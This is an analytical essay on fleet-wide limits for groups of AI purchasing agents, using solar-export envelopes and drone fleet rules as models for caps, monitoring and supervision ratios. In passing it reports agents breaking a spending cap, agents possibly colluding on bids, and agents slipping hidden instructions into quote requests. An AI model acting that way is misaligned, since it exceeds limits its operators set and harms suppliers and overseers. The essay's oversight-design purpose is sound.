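Something other than the agents should enforce hard limits, since the agents in *EAIR* broke a cap even when they could see the total. Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* after reviewing 42 groups of studies. They would leave hard constraints and final authority with accountable people or independently verifiable specialist systems.

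Publishing a threshold helps companies comply with it, but also helps agents work around it. Reid and colleagues argue that participants should not know what triggers a circuit breaker on a shared resource. But a company cannot plan for a limit it doesn't know. One compromise is to publish the hard limits and share the exact warning levels only between the market and the regulator.

Limits on inputs, such as the number of agents or orders, can take effect before any harm occurs, but a fleet may stay within all of them and still cause harm. Limits on outcomes, such as price swings, track the harm more closely but take effect only after it has begun. For collusion, outcomes may be the only useful measure, because none of the eight quantities is a reliable sign of it. For instance, the purchasing agents could all learn to keep their bids low at the suppliers' expense. One way to check for this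 would be to compare the prices they pay with prices for the same parts elsewhere.

A single limit for the whole fleet lets a busy company use capacity that others leave idle, but it also lets that company use up the whole budget. Fixed shares prevent this but waste whatever a less busy company doesn't need. Combining a fleet-wide limit with a ceiling for each company can work better. In one of Mohammadi's tests, a misbehaving group of agents used so much of a shared budget that only 48% of a well-behaved group's work got through. Adding a separate ceiling of 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. If each of the three manufacturers had such a ceiling, the ceilings would add up to 180% of the budget, but the fleet-wide limit would still cap total use.

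### What a single agent's envelope leaves out

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give a formal definition of an operating envelope for one business agent:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

- **Π, permissions:** the actions the agent may take.
- **Σ, domain scope:** the subjects it may reason about.
- **Φ, safety properties:** conditions that must hold throughout every run.
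- **Γ, governance constraints:** the regulations that bind its decisions.
- **Λ, autonomy level:** how independently it may act, from L0, where it only makes recommendations, to L3, where it acts alone and reports afterwards.

In one example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction or file a report but may not approve a loan. One of its safety properties is that it never tells a customer it has reported them. An inspector tests compliance by checking the record of a run step by step. The agent complies if every action is in Π, every step stays within Σ, and all the conditions in Φ and Γ hold. The autonomy level determines how demanding the tests before deployment must be.

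This works for a single agent, but the definition has no term for the number of agents, their combined exposure, a shared model or the links between them. Each of the 300 purchasing agents could therefore pass this test while their combined orders exceeded what the market could absorb, just as the ten devices could overload their supply.

Showing each agent the running total is not enough either, because two agents could both see that 5,000 euros remain and each spend the full amount. Mohammadi's design prevents this with a shared ledger that checks the total and reserves the money in one indivisible step.

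A fleet's envelope can keep the five terms for each agent and add two for the group:

E(fleet) = ⟨E₁, …, Eₙ, A, G⟩

Here A is a set of assumptions about the setting, and G is a set of guarantees by the fleet. Whenever every assumption in A holds, each fleet-level variable in G must stay within its threshold.

### General-purpose agents and bounded domains

A driving system has a road map and a speed range, but someone can ask a general-purpose software agent to do almost anything, which can make its envelope hard to write. Reid and colleagues report that this already blocks deployments, because a conventional risk assessment requires a full list of activities and assessors will not approve an agent whose activities nobody can list.

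The usual answer is to restrict what the agent can do, regardless of what anyone asks of it. A purchasing agent might run on a model that can write poetry and software, but if its only tools search listings, request quotes, and place or cancel orders, its possible effects on the market are far easier to list. Reid and colleagues call this approach "Lock down the operating scope". The operator limits each agent's tools and permissions, considers what the agents could do with them together, and has the agents follow standard procedures. Testers then act as the model and try to break out of the restrictions.

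The operator should also limit an agent's counterparties by listing the services it may contact and blocking the rest. Otherwise, the agent could extend its own reach while running by following links or accepting new channels. Free text is harder to limit, because an agent could put a false statement or a hidden instruction in a quote request. A form with fixed fields leaves less room for either.

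These restrictions make the agent less useful. When the market runs out of a bearing, the purchasing agent cannot email a manufacturer it has never dealt with, negotiate unusual payment terms or search the wider web for a substitute. Reid and colleagues accept that the approach suits narrow, procedural tasks. They suggest that agents with broader tasks might submit each plan for approval, or earn trust gradually as an apprentice does, but they point out that nobody can hold an AI system accountable as they would an apprentice.

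The objection therefore still applies to agents with open web access and broad credentials. An operator can cap such an agent's spending if every payment goes through one account, but that cap does not limit harm through other channels, such as leaked data.

### The purchasing fleet's envelope

Each assumption and guarantee needs a unit, a sampling interval, a threshold and a required response. An inspector cannot measure compliance with a rule such as "The agents shall not overload the market." The faster a quantity can change, the shorter its sampling interval must be. The purchasing fleet can commit 50,000 euros a minute, so hourly sampling could miss a breach until it had grown by almost 3 million euros. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, halving the sampling interval halves the expected delay before a monitor detects a problem.

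The envelope lists its assumptions first. If one fails, nobody can rely on the guarantees, and the response in the last column applies. In this fleet's fallback state, agents place no new orders, but supervisors can still cancel existing ones.

| Assumption about the setting | Unit | Sampling interval | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market's delay in answering an order | Seconds | 10 seconds | At most ____ | All agents enter the fallback state |
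| Age of the market's record of total exposure | Seconds | Before each order | At most ____ | Market refuses new orders |
| Time during which a buyer can cancel an order | Minutes | Before each order | At least ____ | A supervisor must approve the order |
| Unregistered agents found on the market | Agents | 1 minute | At most ____ | Market blocks them and recounts the fleet |

While these assumptions hold, the fleet guarantees the following:

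| Guarantee by the fleet | Unit | Sampling interval | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents | Agents | 1 minute | At most ____ | Market admits no more agents |
| Agents bidding on any one part | Agents | 10 seconds | At most ____ | Market queues further bids |
| Orders and quote requests | Number per second | 1 second | At most ____ | Market delays the excess |
| Counterparties of any one agent | Agents | At each change of permissions | At most ____ | Company removes links |
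| Unrecoverable commitments, whole fleet | Euros per hour and per day | Before each order | At most ____ | Market refuses the order |
| Unrecoverable commitments, each company | Euros per hour and per day | Before each order | At most ____ | Market refuses the order |
| Agents running any one model | Percentage of active agents | At registration and daily | At most ____ | Market registers no more agents on that model; companies submit a plan to reduce the share |
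| New agents started by existing agents | Agents per hour | At each request | At most ____ | Market refuses registration |
| Agents per supervisor on duty | Agents | 1 minute | At most ____ | Company pauses the excess agents |
| Longest wait for a supervisor's answer | Minutes | 1 minute | At most ____ | Company pauses the agents that are waiting |
| Gap between prices paid and prices elsewhere | Percent | Daily | At most ____ | Market investigates and informs the regulator |

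The current fleet may fail some of these lines once the blanks are filled in with numbers. For example, if no more than 50% of agents could use the same model, 30 of the 180 agents would have to switch to other models. Shutting agents down instead would mean stopping 60, because each shutdown also shrinks the fleet.

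## Calculating the limits

To find the number for each blank in the purchasing fleet's envelope, a regulator or developer chooses the most harm they will accept, writes a formula connecting that harm to something they can limit, and solves for the limit. The inputs in the calculations below are illustrative, and a real fleet would need its own.

### How many drones an area can hold

Suppose drones fly in random directions at one height over a district of area A, and an encounter happens whenever two of them come within a distance r of each other. Relative to any other drone, each drone sweeps a strip 2r wide. At a relative speed v, it covers new ground at a rate of 2rv per second, so the chance that a particular drone lies in that new ground is 2rv/A per second. N drones make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which gives:

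Encounters per second = N(N − 1)/2 × 2rv/A

With r = 50 metres, v = 20 metres per second and A = 25 square kilometres, each pair of drones has 0.288 encounters an hour. Twenty drones form 190 pairs and have about 55 encounters an hour, while 40 drones form 780 pairs and have about 225. Doubling the fleet therefore roughly quadruples the total and doubles the number per drone, from about 5.5 an hour to 11. If the regulator accepts at most 100 encounters an hour, the limit is 26 drones, because a 27th would raise the rate from 94 to 101.

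Drones can encounter each other without colliding, so the right ceiling depends on how reliably they avoid each other. If avoidance fails once in 10,000 encounters, 20 drones have a failure about every 183 hours, and 40 drones have one about every 45 hours.

The formula is inaccurate when flights are not random. Drones share depots and popular destinations, and if 20 of them spend all their time in a fifth of the district, they have about 274 encounters an hour instead of 55. Separating them by height reduces encounters. Four layers of five drones contain only 40 pairs that can meet, which lowers the figure to about 12, provided no drone changes height. The formula also requires the drones' speed relative to each other, which is easily confused with their speed over the ground. Drones that fly at 20 metres per second over the ground in random directions have an average relative speed of about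 25, which raises the figure from 55 to 70.

The number of pairs grows in the same way for software agents, although they aren't separated by physical distance. If N agents each bid on one of M parts chosen at random, the expected number of pairs bidding on the same part is N(N − 1)/(2M). With 3,000 parts, 300 agents produce about 15 such pairs and 600 produce about 60. These figures are probably underestimates, since a shortage sends many agents to the same part at once.

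### How many agents may run one model

Suppose each purchasing agent has a 0.01 chance of a serious error in any hour, and an agent that errs commits its full 10,000 euros. Suppose also that a tenth of this chance comes from faults in the model, which affect every agent running it. (Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor.) The 180 agents on one model then err together about once in 1,000 hours and commit 1.8 million euros. If the fleet runs day and night, this happens about nine times a year.

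Independent errors alone would almost never cause such a loss. They affect one or two of the 180 agents in a typical hour, and ten or more less than once in 100,000 hours. The average loss hides this difference, because it is 18,000 euros an hour whether or not the agents share any faults. The limit therefore has to come from the largest loss the market can bear:

Most agents on one model = loss ceiling ÷ commitment per agent

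A ceiling of 1 million euros allows 100 agents per model, so 80 of the 180 would have to switch, and the fleet of 300 would need at least three models.

The cap makes shared failures smaller but more frequent. If all 300 agents ran one model, they would commit 3 million euros together about once every 1,000 hours. With 100 agents on each of three models, a failure of 1 million euros would occur about once every 333 hours. The average loss from shared faults is 3,000 euros an hour in both cases. The cap is worthwhile if the market can absorb 1 million euros at a time but not 3 million.

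Nobody can estimate the shared tenth well without having seen several shared failures. An error in the estimate doesn't change the cap of 100, because the shared tenth affects only how often shared failures occur. The cap depends on how quickly someone stops the agents. If stopping them takes two hours instead of one, each agent commits 20,000 euros and the cap falls to 50.

A more serious problem is that different models can share faults, as Kim and colleagues' finding about identical wrong answers suggests. Suppose one in five of the shared faults affects every model. The whole fleet then errs together about once in 5,000 hours and commits 3 million euros, however evenly the companies have spread their agents across models. To keep that loss to 1 million, the market needs to check a limit on total commitments before each order.

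### How many contacts an agent may have

If one harmful action triggers R others on average, those trigger R² more, then R³, and so on. When R is below 1, the series has a finite sum:

Total actions = 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

Suppose each contact passes on an error with a chance of 0.05. An agent with 9 contacts has R = 0.45, and one initial error leads to 1.8 actions in total, counting the first. With 18 contacts, R = 0.9 and the total is 10, so doubling the contacts multiplies the harm by more than five. At 20 contacts, R reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite total, so an outbreak may spread until few unaffected agents remain. Keeping the total to 4 actions or fewer requires an R of at most 0.75, which allows up to 15 contacts.

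That ceiling of 4 is an average, and individual outbreaks vary widely. With 15 contacts, 46% of errors trigger nothing further, but about one in ten grows to ten actions or more. If the tenth action does irreversible damage, a limit based on the average is too loose.

Averaging the number of contacts is also risky. Suppose half the agents have 3 contacts and half have 27, so the mean is still 15. If each agent receives messages from as many others as it sends to, nine out of ten messages go to the agents with 27 contacts. An agent that receives an error then has 24.6 contacts on average, and R is 1.23. The limit of 15 must therefore apply to every agent.

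The formula assumes that each contact is an agent not yet affected, with an independent chance of being fooled. In a fleet of 300, a large outbreak soon reaches agents it has already affected, so the formula overstates its size. But contacts that run the same model may all accept the same false message, which makes large outbreaks more likely than the formula predicts, even if the average chance of being fooled is right.

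### How many agents a supervisor can handle

The limit for supervision comes from the time that alerts take:

Supervisors occupied = agents × alerts per agent per hour × minutes per alert ÷ 60

If 300 agents each raise 0.2 alerts an hour and each alert takes a supervisor 4 minutes, the alerts fully occupy 4 of the 5 supervisors. With 375 agents, they fully occupy all 5.

A limit of 375 would still be too high, because alerts do not arrive evenly. If alerts arrive at random, the time to judge each one varies widely around 4 minutes, and all five supervisors share one queue, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 2 minutes with 300 agents. With 356 agents, the supervisors are busy 95% of the time and the average wait is 14 minutes. With 375, they have no spare time to work off a backlog, so the queue tends to grow without limit.

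The total for the purchasing fleet is misleading because its supervisors do not share a queue. Each company has 100 agents, whose alerts take 80 minutes of work every hour. The companies with two supervisors can keep up, but the third company's only supervisor falls 20 minutes further behind every hour, even though the fleet as a whole has a supervisor to spare. The ratio of agents to supervisors therefore has to hold within each company. At a limit of 80% occupancy, each supervisor can oversee 60 agents, so the third company must remove 40 agents or hire another supervisor.

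Shared failures break the assumption that alerts arrive at random. If the 180 agents on one model all raise an alert at once, they create 12 hours of work. Even if the companies pooled their staff, they would have only one supervisor's worth of spare time, so clearing the alerts would take 12 hours. All five supervisors could drop their routine work and finish in 2.4 hours, but 144 routine alerts would pile up while they did. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the system-wide failures that concern them. Hiring for such a surge would be expensive, so it makes more sense to let a supervisor pause every agent on a model with one decision.

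The 4-minute figure is also uncertain because busy people may slow down or judge less carefully. Researchers have studied this problem in drone pilots.

### How electricity networks divide a limit

A limit on a total does not specify how to divide it among the agents. Australian electricity networks have to decide this every few minutes, because rooftop solar systems in one area all tend to export at full power around midday. Too much export raises the local voltage or overloads equipment. A fixed limit that is safe on the worst day of the year wastes capacity on most other days, so several networks now use dynamic operating envelopes.

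*Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes* (Nimalsiri, Mahdavi and Ratnam, 2026), a study for the national science agency, describes how networks calculate the envelopes in two steps. They first estimate hosting capacity, the most generation that part of the network can accept without breaking its voltage or equipment limits. They then divide any spare capacity among the homes.

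SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023), the final report on a trial by the South Australian distributor, describes this in practice. Every 15 minutes, software uses weather data to estimate each site's consumption and solar output, then adds up the estimates for each of more than 75,000 local transformers. It compares each total with the transformer's hosting capacity and shares out the difference. The company cannot monitor most of its low-voltage network directly, so it modelled some typical networks in detail and assigned every other transformer to a category.

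A simpler method uses only the transformer's own load and divides its spare capacity among the customers. It needs very little data, but CSIRO rates it the least accurate of the methods it compared because it ignores voltage. This matters because voltage was the only network condition that restricted exports in the South Australian trial, where the equipment never came close enough to overheating to trigger a limit.

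SA Power Networks divides the spare capacity using a method it calls a waterline. Each home first receives an equal share, and any capacity it cannot use is divided among the others. Suppose four homes with systems of 3, 5, 8 and 10 kilowatts share 18 kilowatts. An equal share is 4.5 kilowatts, but the smallest system can use only 3. Dividing the remaining 1.5 among the other three homes gives them 5 kilowatts each, which uses all 18.

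The distributor then sends each inverter its limit. The inverter adjusts its output to comply, or drops to a fallback such as 1.5 kilowatts if new limits stop arriving. According to the University of Melbourne's *Project EDGE* page, a main advantage of this approach is that the distributor can protect its network without directly controlling customers' devices. The parts market is in a similar position because it does not run the purchasing agents.

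### What the trials found

An early field trial, described in ARENA's *Analysis of the VPP dynamic network constraint management*, ran from July 2019 to December 2020. It let 1,000 South Australian homes with solar panels and Tesla batteries exceed the normal export limit when the network had spare capacity. A later trial, which began in 2021, offered customers in congested areas a choice between a fixed limit of 1.5 kilowatts per phase and a flexible one of 1.5 to 10. More than 400 households took part.

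On average, their limit was 10 kilowatts or the full size of their system 99.4% of the time, against a target of 98%. More than 99.5% of daytime voltage readings were acceptable. The fixed limit had restricted exports almost all year to prevent a problem that arose less than 1% of the time.

The legal limit is 253 volts where a home connects to the network. SA Power Networks accepted readings below 258 volts at the inverter because it assumed a 2% voltage rise in the customer's own wiring. If the rise in some homes is only 1%, a reading just below 258 volts means about 255 volts at the connection, which is over the limit.

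AusNet, a distributor in neighbouring Victoria, set much less generous limits in the same trial, restricting its customers to some degree about 75% of the time. The customers still gained, because AusNet had selected those who would otherwise have had fixed limits below 3 kilowatts, many of them zero, and their flexible limits averaged 2.93 kilowatts in daylight. The network caused only some of the restrictions. About 12% of the limits AusNet issued came from the calculated capacity of a substation, while a third were intermediate steps in an algorithm that raised each customer's limit gradually while checking the voltage. AusNet also considered its statistical method suitable only while fewer than about 30% of customers had flexible limits. A method of calculating limits can therefore become unsuitable above a certain fleet size.

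The South Australian figure has a similar weakness. Most homes on the network still had fixed limits, so the participants shared capacity that other homes could not use. Limits may fall more often as more homes join.

During the trial, one faulty weather reading stopped the South Australian software from producing new limits for any site. It had already calculated limits up to an hour ahead, and when those ran out, sites without a manual setting fell back to 1.5 kilowatts. This protected the network but cut exports that it could have carried. The company decided that sites without new limits should fall back after four hours instead of 30 minutes. The longer delay avoids needless cuts but lets inverters run longer without an up-to-date limit.

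### The dispute over fair shares

Homes at the far end of a power line raise the voltage more for each kilowatt they export. Suppose the voltage on a line can rise by 12 units, and each exported kilowatt raises it by 1 unit if it comes from a nearby home but 3 if it comes from a distant one. Maximising total exports gives the nearby home 12 kilowatts and the distant home nothing. Equal limits give each home 3 kilowatts, halving the total to 6.

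A compromise is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the two limits. Doubling a small limit then counts as much as doubling a large one, and neither home receives zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This gives the nearby home 6 kilowatts and the distant home 2, for a total of 8. The distant home gets more than it does when the rule maximises exports, but less than an equal share.

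Nimalsiri and colleagues compared such rules in a simulation of a line with 123 homes, of which 90 had solar. They also tested a rule that keeps each limit as close as possible to what the home asks for, and a weighted version that favours homes with a poor position on the line or poor past allocations. They scored fairness with Jain's index:

Jain's index = (sum of x)² ÷ (n × sum of x²)

Here x is the fraction of its request that each home receives, and n is the number of homes. If two homes receive 100% and 50% of their requests, the score is 0.9. A score of 1 means that every home receives the same fraction.

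| Rule | Total exports (kW) | Limit for a home at the end of the line that wanted 3.65 kW | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 99 | 1.07 | 0.34 |
| Maximum total | 260 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Sum of logarithms | 248 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Close to request | 285 | 1.75 | 0.82 |
| Close to request, weighted | 272 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

Two rules beat the one that maximises the total, probably because the maximising rule ignored how much power homes could use. It gave 4.9 kilowatts to a home that had requested only 3.9. Equal limits scored low on fairness when measured by requests met, but the same allocation would score a perfect 1 if measured by kilowatts received. People therefore have to decide what they want to distribute evenly before they use the index to compare rules.

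In consultations that SA Power Networks cites, a small majority preferred equal shares of export capacity, partly because equal shares don't penalize homes at the end of the line. However, they restrict owners of large systems more heavily. Shares in proportion to system size would treat those owners better, but Nimalsiri and colleagues point out that larger systems tend to belong to richer households. The choice also affects people without solar panels, because higher total exports can lower electricity prices for everyone.

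In its *Export limit guidance note* (2024), the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) leans towards efficiency over equal shares. It cites trials in which equal shares led to poor overall outcomes, especially when many homes had solar and the network was often full. It asks distributors to start from the most efficient allocation, consult on alternatives, and depart from it only as far as customers and other stakeholders prefer, but it accepts equal shares as a starting point while distributors improve their data.

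The guidance is not binding. In its *Submission to AER Draft interim export limit guidance note* (2024), the consumer advocacy group PIAC urged the regulator to issue binding rules so that allocation would be transparent and consistent between distributors. According to AER's explanatory statement, respondents disagreed about both binding principles and consistency, and some distributors saw a tension between equity and cost.

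Part of this dispute is about how much capacity to give up for fairness, and a calculation can at least show how much is lost. In simulations for *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (2026), the strictest fairness setting narrowed the average envelope by about 14% compared with a looser one. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) looks for the fairest allocation that does not increase wasted solar energy by more than an amount chosen in advance. Nimalsiri and colleagues instead suggest compensating any home that receives less than an equal share, but only for capacity it had intended to use.

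### Dividing the purchasing fleet's budget

Suppose the parts market limits the three manufacturers to a combined 1 million euros of commitments an hour, and they ask for 200,000, 300,000 and 900,000. A waterline gives the first two everything they ask for and the third 500,000. Fixed equal shares would give the third only 333,000 and leave 167,000 unused.

Dividing the budget in proportion to requests gives the third company 643,000, but rewards exaggeration. If the company doubles its request to 1.8 million, it receives 783,000 and the others lose more than a third of their allocations. Under the waterline it still receives 500,000, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Nimalsiri and colleagues recognise that requests may be false and suggest checking them against equipment ratings and past meter readings. Past orders can be checked in the market, but a purchasing agent has no equipment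 that physically limits what it could use. This is a good reason to prefer the waterline for software agents, even where it would waste capacity on a power line.

However, a company can increase its total allocation under this method by registering as two companies. If the third company does this and each registration asks for 450,000, the two receive 533,000 between them and the second company's allocation falls to 267,000. Checking who owns each account also guards against this.

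### Safety margins

All of these limits depend on estimated inputs. The table shows what happens if one input to each calculation is 50% worse than estimated.

| Limit and target | Limit from the best estimate | Input that is 50% worse | Result if the fleet stays at that limit | Limit that still meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in the district, for at most 100 encounters an hour | 26 | Encounters per pair | 140 encounters an hour | 22 |
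| Agents on one model, for a loss of at most 1 million euros | 100 | Time before someone stops the agents | Loss of 1.5 million euros | 66 |
| Contacts per agent, for at most 4 actions in total | 15 | Chance of passing on an error | R is 1.125, so the total has no finite limit | 10 |
| Agents for five pooled supervisors, with four occupied | 300 | Minutes per alert | Six supervisors' work for five people, so the queue keeps growing | 200 |

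The consequences of miscalculating a limit depend on which limit it is. Allowing too many drones, or too many agents on one model, causes a breach about as large as the mistake. A similar mistake in the limits on contacts or supervision takes the fleet past the point where errors or alerts accumulate faster than anyone can deal with them. Those limits need the widest margins, even if their inputs are no less certain than the others.

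*Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* uses a restriction factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the calculated capacity, which is a simple way to state a margin. To protect against the errors in the table, the factor would be about 0.85 for drones and 0.67 for contacts. It should be applied only once, at the end of the calculation. If four people each take 20% off the same limit without telling the others, only 41% of it remains, and nobody can tell how much margin it includes. Too much caution also leaves capacity unused, which is why the AER wants distributors to avoid unreasonably low fixed limits.

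Better information can reduce the margin. Nimalsiri and colleagues note that recalculating more often leaves less time for a forecast to go wrong, although some uncertainty always remains.

Where no formula fits, an assessor can set the boundary from records, as Christensen and colleagues do for a single system. They hold back some records of acceptable conditions and choose a threshold score that wrongly excludes no more than a stated fraction of them. For the parts market, the records could describe hours when it worked well. But that fraction limits only how often the envelope rejects good conditions. Their method also puts every known bad condition outside the boundary, but this doesn't help with failures that nobody has recorded, such as a shared fault that has never occurred.

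A margin can also become out of date. Hill (December 2026) reported in *Export limits eased for big rooftop PV systems* that strict limits on solar exports had eased in Australia's largest isolated grid as batteries evened out the daily swing in demand. A change in conditions could also make an existing limit unsafe. If a new version of a model made agents twice as likely to pass on an error, the limit of 15 contacts would fall to 7.

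## Limiting numbers and supervision: what drone authorities do

Aviation authorities already regulate density and supervision in real fleets, mostly by capping how many drones one person may supervise, how many one operator may run, or both. An inspector can check these caps against a staff roster and a list of aircraft. But neither cap accounts for drones that other operators are flying in the same place, and authorities have only recently begun to regulate that.

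### Drones that fly together and drones that fly apart

In March 2024, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of regulators that drafts model rules for drones, published Annex B to CS-UAS, its recommended certification standards. The annex addresses multiple simultaneous operations and covers both aircraft that fly relative to one another and aircraft that fly independently (Unmanned Airspace, *New JARUS document CS-UAS Annex B supports multiple simultaneous unmanned operations*). EuDroneport's *Management of Multiple Simultaneous UA Flight Operation* gives light shows and heavy lifting as examples of relative flight. *Multiple simultaneous operations*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives logistics as an example of independent flight.

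In a light show, each drone's correct position depends on where its neighbours are, so the applicant has to demonstrate that the drones keep their spacing and that the rest stay clear when one fails. For deliveries, the applicant has to demonstrate that unrelated routes stay apart and that one supervisor can handle several unrelated problems. The supervisor of a 300-drone show may only have to decide whether to stop the show, while 20 delivery drones could each have a different problem over a different street. A supervision ratio that is safe for a light show is therefore a poor guide to the ratio for deliveries.

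The annex assumes that people cannot adequately manage each aircraft, or keep everyone else in the area safe, without automated systems. A pilot's skill therefore can't be the main evidence for safety. The applicant has to show that the automation works, including when the link to the supervisor fails.

Guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) is narrower. It defines swarming as controlling several aircraft collectively rather than individually. It applies to rotary-wing drones that stay within the pilot's sight, so it covers a light show but not a delivery fleet spread across a city.

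### The American ban and its waivers

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Part 107 rules for small drones flown within sight bar one person from piloting more than one aircraft at a time. The FAA can waive the ban for an operator that makes a convincing safety case, and drone light shows rely on these waivers.

Ljungren (2024) describes a safety case for a waiver granted to Asylon, a security drone company. The request was for relief from the requirement to keep the drone in sight, the rules on visual observers, and the limit of one aircraft per person. The case set out the minimum equipment, the procedures before and during flight, and the qualifications of the remote operators. It also included a checklist that the company could reuse across the country to assess each location. The permission therefore depended on the aircraft, people and procedures together, not only on the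 number of drones.

This approach is thorough but slow, because the FAA has to judge each operator's case separately. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) concludes that case-by-case approval is unsustainable now that there are so many drones and operators.

Drone delivery companies operate under Part 135, the rules for air carriers. According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, a basic operator may have up to five pilots and five aircraft, while a standard operator has no preset limit. The FAA intends to keep drone delivery under Part 135 until it has finalised new rules and completed the preparatory work for them.

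### Fleet caps in the proposed Part 108

The FAA (2025) proposed those rules in August 2025 as Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Lower-risk operations would need a permit and higher-risk ones a certificate. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* treats limited fleet size as a sign of lower risk, along with limited weight and scope.

The cap on aircraft numbers depends on the kind of permit. *Matt Sloane Read the Entire FAA Part 108 NPRM* (Sloane, 2025) lists a cap of 100 aircraft for package delivery and one for recreation. The cap is 25 for agriculture, surveying, training, demonstrations and "civic interest" work, which is mainly for public bodies. Flight tests have no cap but must take place over very sparsely populated areas.

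A delivery company would need a certificate rather than a permit to operate more than 100 aircraft or to serve a city centre. Supply Chain Dive reports that permit holders could fly drones of up to 55 pounds over suburbs and less populated areas, while certificate holders could fly drones of up to 110 pounds over areas of any density. The FAA would examine certificate applicants more thoroughly and require them to have a safety management system and a training programme.

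A certificate may not always allow a larger fleet. Under the FAA's concept of operations, certificate holders could have more aircraft. But *Part 108* (2025), by the aerial survey company Woolpert, interprets the proposal as keeping the cap of 25 aircraft for surveyors with certificates. On that reading, a certificate would still let surveyors fly heavier drones and work in busier places.

It is also unclear what the caps count. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2025), in *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter*, describes "active aircraft" as those in use and listed on the permit application. He wants operators to be allowed a larger pool so they can replace a drone that needs repair without updating the FAA. Sloane describes the cap as a limit on aircraft operating at the same time. If each drone spends two-thirds of its working day charging and loading, a cap of 100 listed drones keeps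 about 33 in the air, while a cap of 100 drones flying at once could allow three times that traffic from a pool of 300.

Companies disagree about whether fleet size is a good measure of risk. *A rule for the future*, from Alphabet's drone delivery company Wing, supports tiers based partly on fleet size. Amazon wants all package delivery to meet the stricter standard regardless of fleet size, according to UAS Vision's *Amazon Comments on Proposed FAA Drone Regulations*. Amazon has a point, since a drone that falls on someone does the same damage whether its owner has ten drones or a thousand. But removing the less strict permit option would probably burden small rivals more than Amazon itself.

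Other operators think the caps are too strict. Zoldi reports in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* that most operators at an industry summit said they would have to stop their current operations under the proposal. Some public safety agencies, for instance, have waivers with no limit on fleet size. Sloane expects those agencies to be able to keep flying under their waivers, which weakens the objection for them but not for companies.

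A permit for 100 drones would not automatically let a few people supervise them. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case, and Sloane reads the FAA's draft as requiring one person per drone until standards exist. Zoldi reads it as allowing a single supervisor for a whole fleet in some scenarios but requiring one person per drone in others, even when the drones fly themselves.

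This ratio could matter more to a delivery company than the cap on its fleet. The proposed rest rules would limit each person to 50 hours of work a week. To keep 100 drones in the air for 14 hours a day, seven days a week, a company would need 9,800 hours of supervision a week at one person per drone, or 196 people working the maximum hours. It would need ten people if each supervised 20 drones.

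These rules are not yet final, so the caps could still change. In January 2026 the FAA (2026) reopened public comments on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible to one another. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December.

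### Risk scores and traffic services in Europe

For flights between simple low-risk operations and those that need full certification, European authorities assess the risk of the operation instead of setting a standard fleet cap. They use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), another JARUS method. EASA, the European Union's aviation agency, adapted SORA version 2.5 with few amendments.

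An applicant first scores the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size, its speed and the density of people below. They then score the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, which depends mainly on the airspace. The two scores determine a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the design, the crew and the operator's procedures.

The number of drones is not an input to either score. The air score concerns crewed aircraft, so it excludes collisions between a swarm's own drones, which are the most likely kind in a swarm. The ground score has a similar gap because its safety target is at most one death per million flight hours. If 100 drones only just met this target and each flew ten hours a day, they would cause one death every 1,000 days on average, or about every 2.7 years. With 1,000 drones, it would be one every 100 days, although every flight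 had met the same target.

U-space, the EU's system of digital traffic services, deals with part of this problem. Member states can designate zones in which drone operators must use these services. A provider authorises a flight only if its planned route does not overlap in space and time with that of an already authorised flight. Providers process requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. Other services identify drones remotely, show nearby traffic and warn of airspace restrictions.

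A formation is hard to fit into this system because its drones fly close together on purpose. One solution is to reserve a single block of airspace for the whole group. The traffic service can then keep other flights out of the block, but it does not check the spacing inside, so the formation's operator has to provide evidence about that spacing.

### Japan's change from a limit to a condition

Japan issued guidelines in 2025 for one pilot operating several drones at once. In a June 2026 revision, it dropped the upper limit on drones per pilot, provided operators verify their risk measures as the number rises.

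The *Simultaneous Multi-UAS Operation checklist* (2025) from NEDO, a Japanese government agency that funds technology, shows how an operator can present its evidence. It covers Category II flights, in which the operator keeps bystanders out of the area under the flight path. Its use is optional, but operators who use it must keep it at their premises and show it to the authority on request. Completing it does not guarantee approval, so the authority still has to judge the evidence.

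Under the revised guidelines, an operator with better automation can justify a higher ratio without waiting for a new rule. A fixed limit applies equally to reliable and unreliable systems, and it goes out of date as the technology improves. But a small trial may miss faults that will occur regularly in a large fleet. Suppose a drone loses its position signal once in 1,000 hours of flight. This will probably not happen in a trial with five drones flying for 20 hours each, but it will happen about every two days in a fleet of 50 flying ten hours a day. Uneventful flights are therefore not enough, and verification has to include faults that the operator causes on purpose.

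### How many drones one person can supervise

The research on supervision supports caution more clearly than it supports any particular ratio of drones to supervisors. Automation can reduce the work of managing several drones, but researchers have found that bottlenecks sometimes remain even with more automation and better displays. Automating one task may do little to help with the others. Supervisors of highly automated drones can also lose track of what is happening and then perform worse when they have to step in. This is a particular problem when the automation is unreliable, which is also when they have to step in most often.

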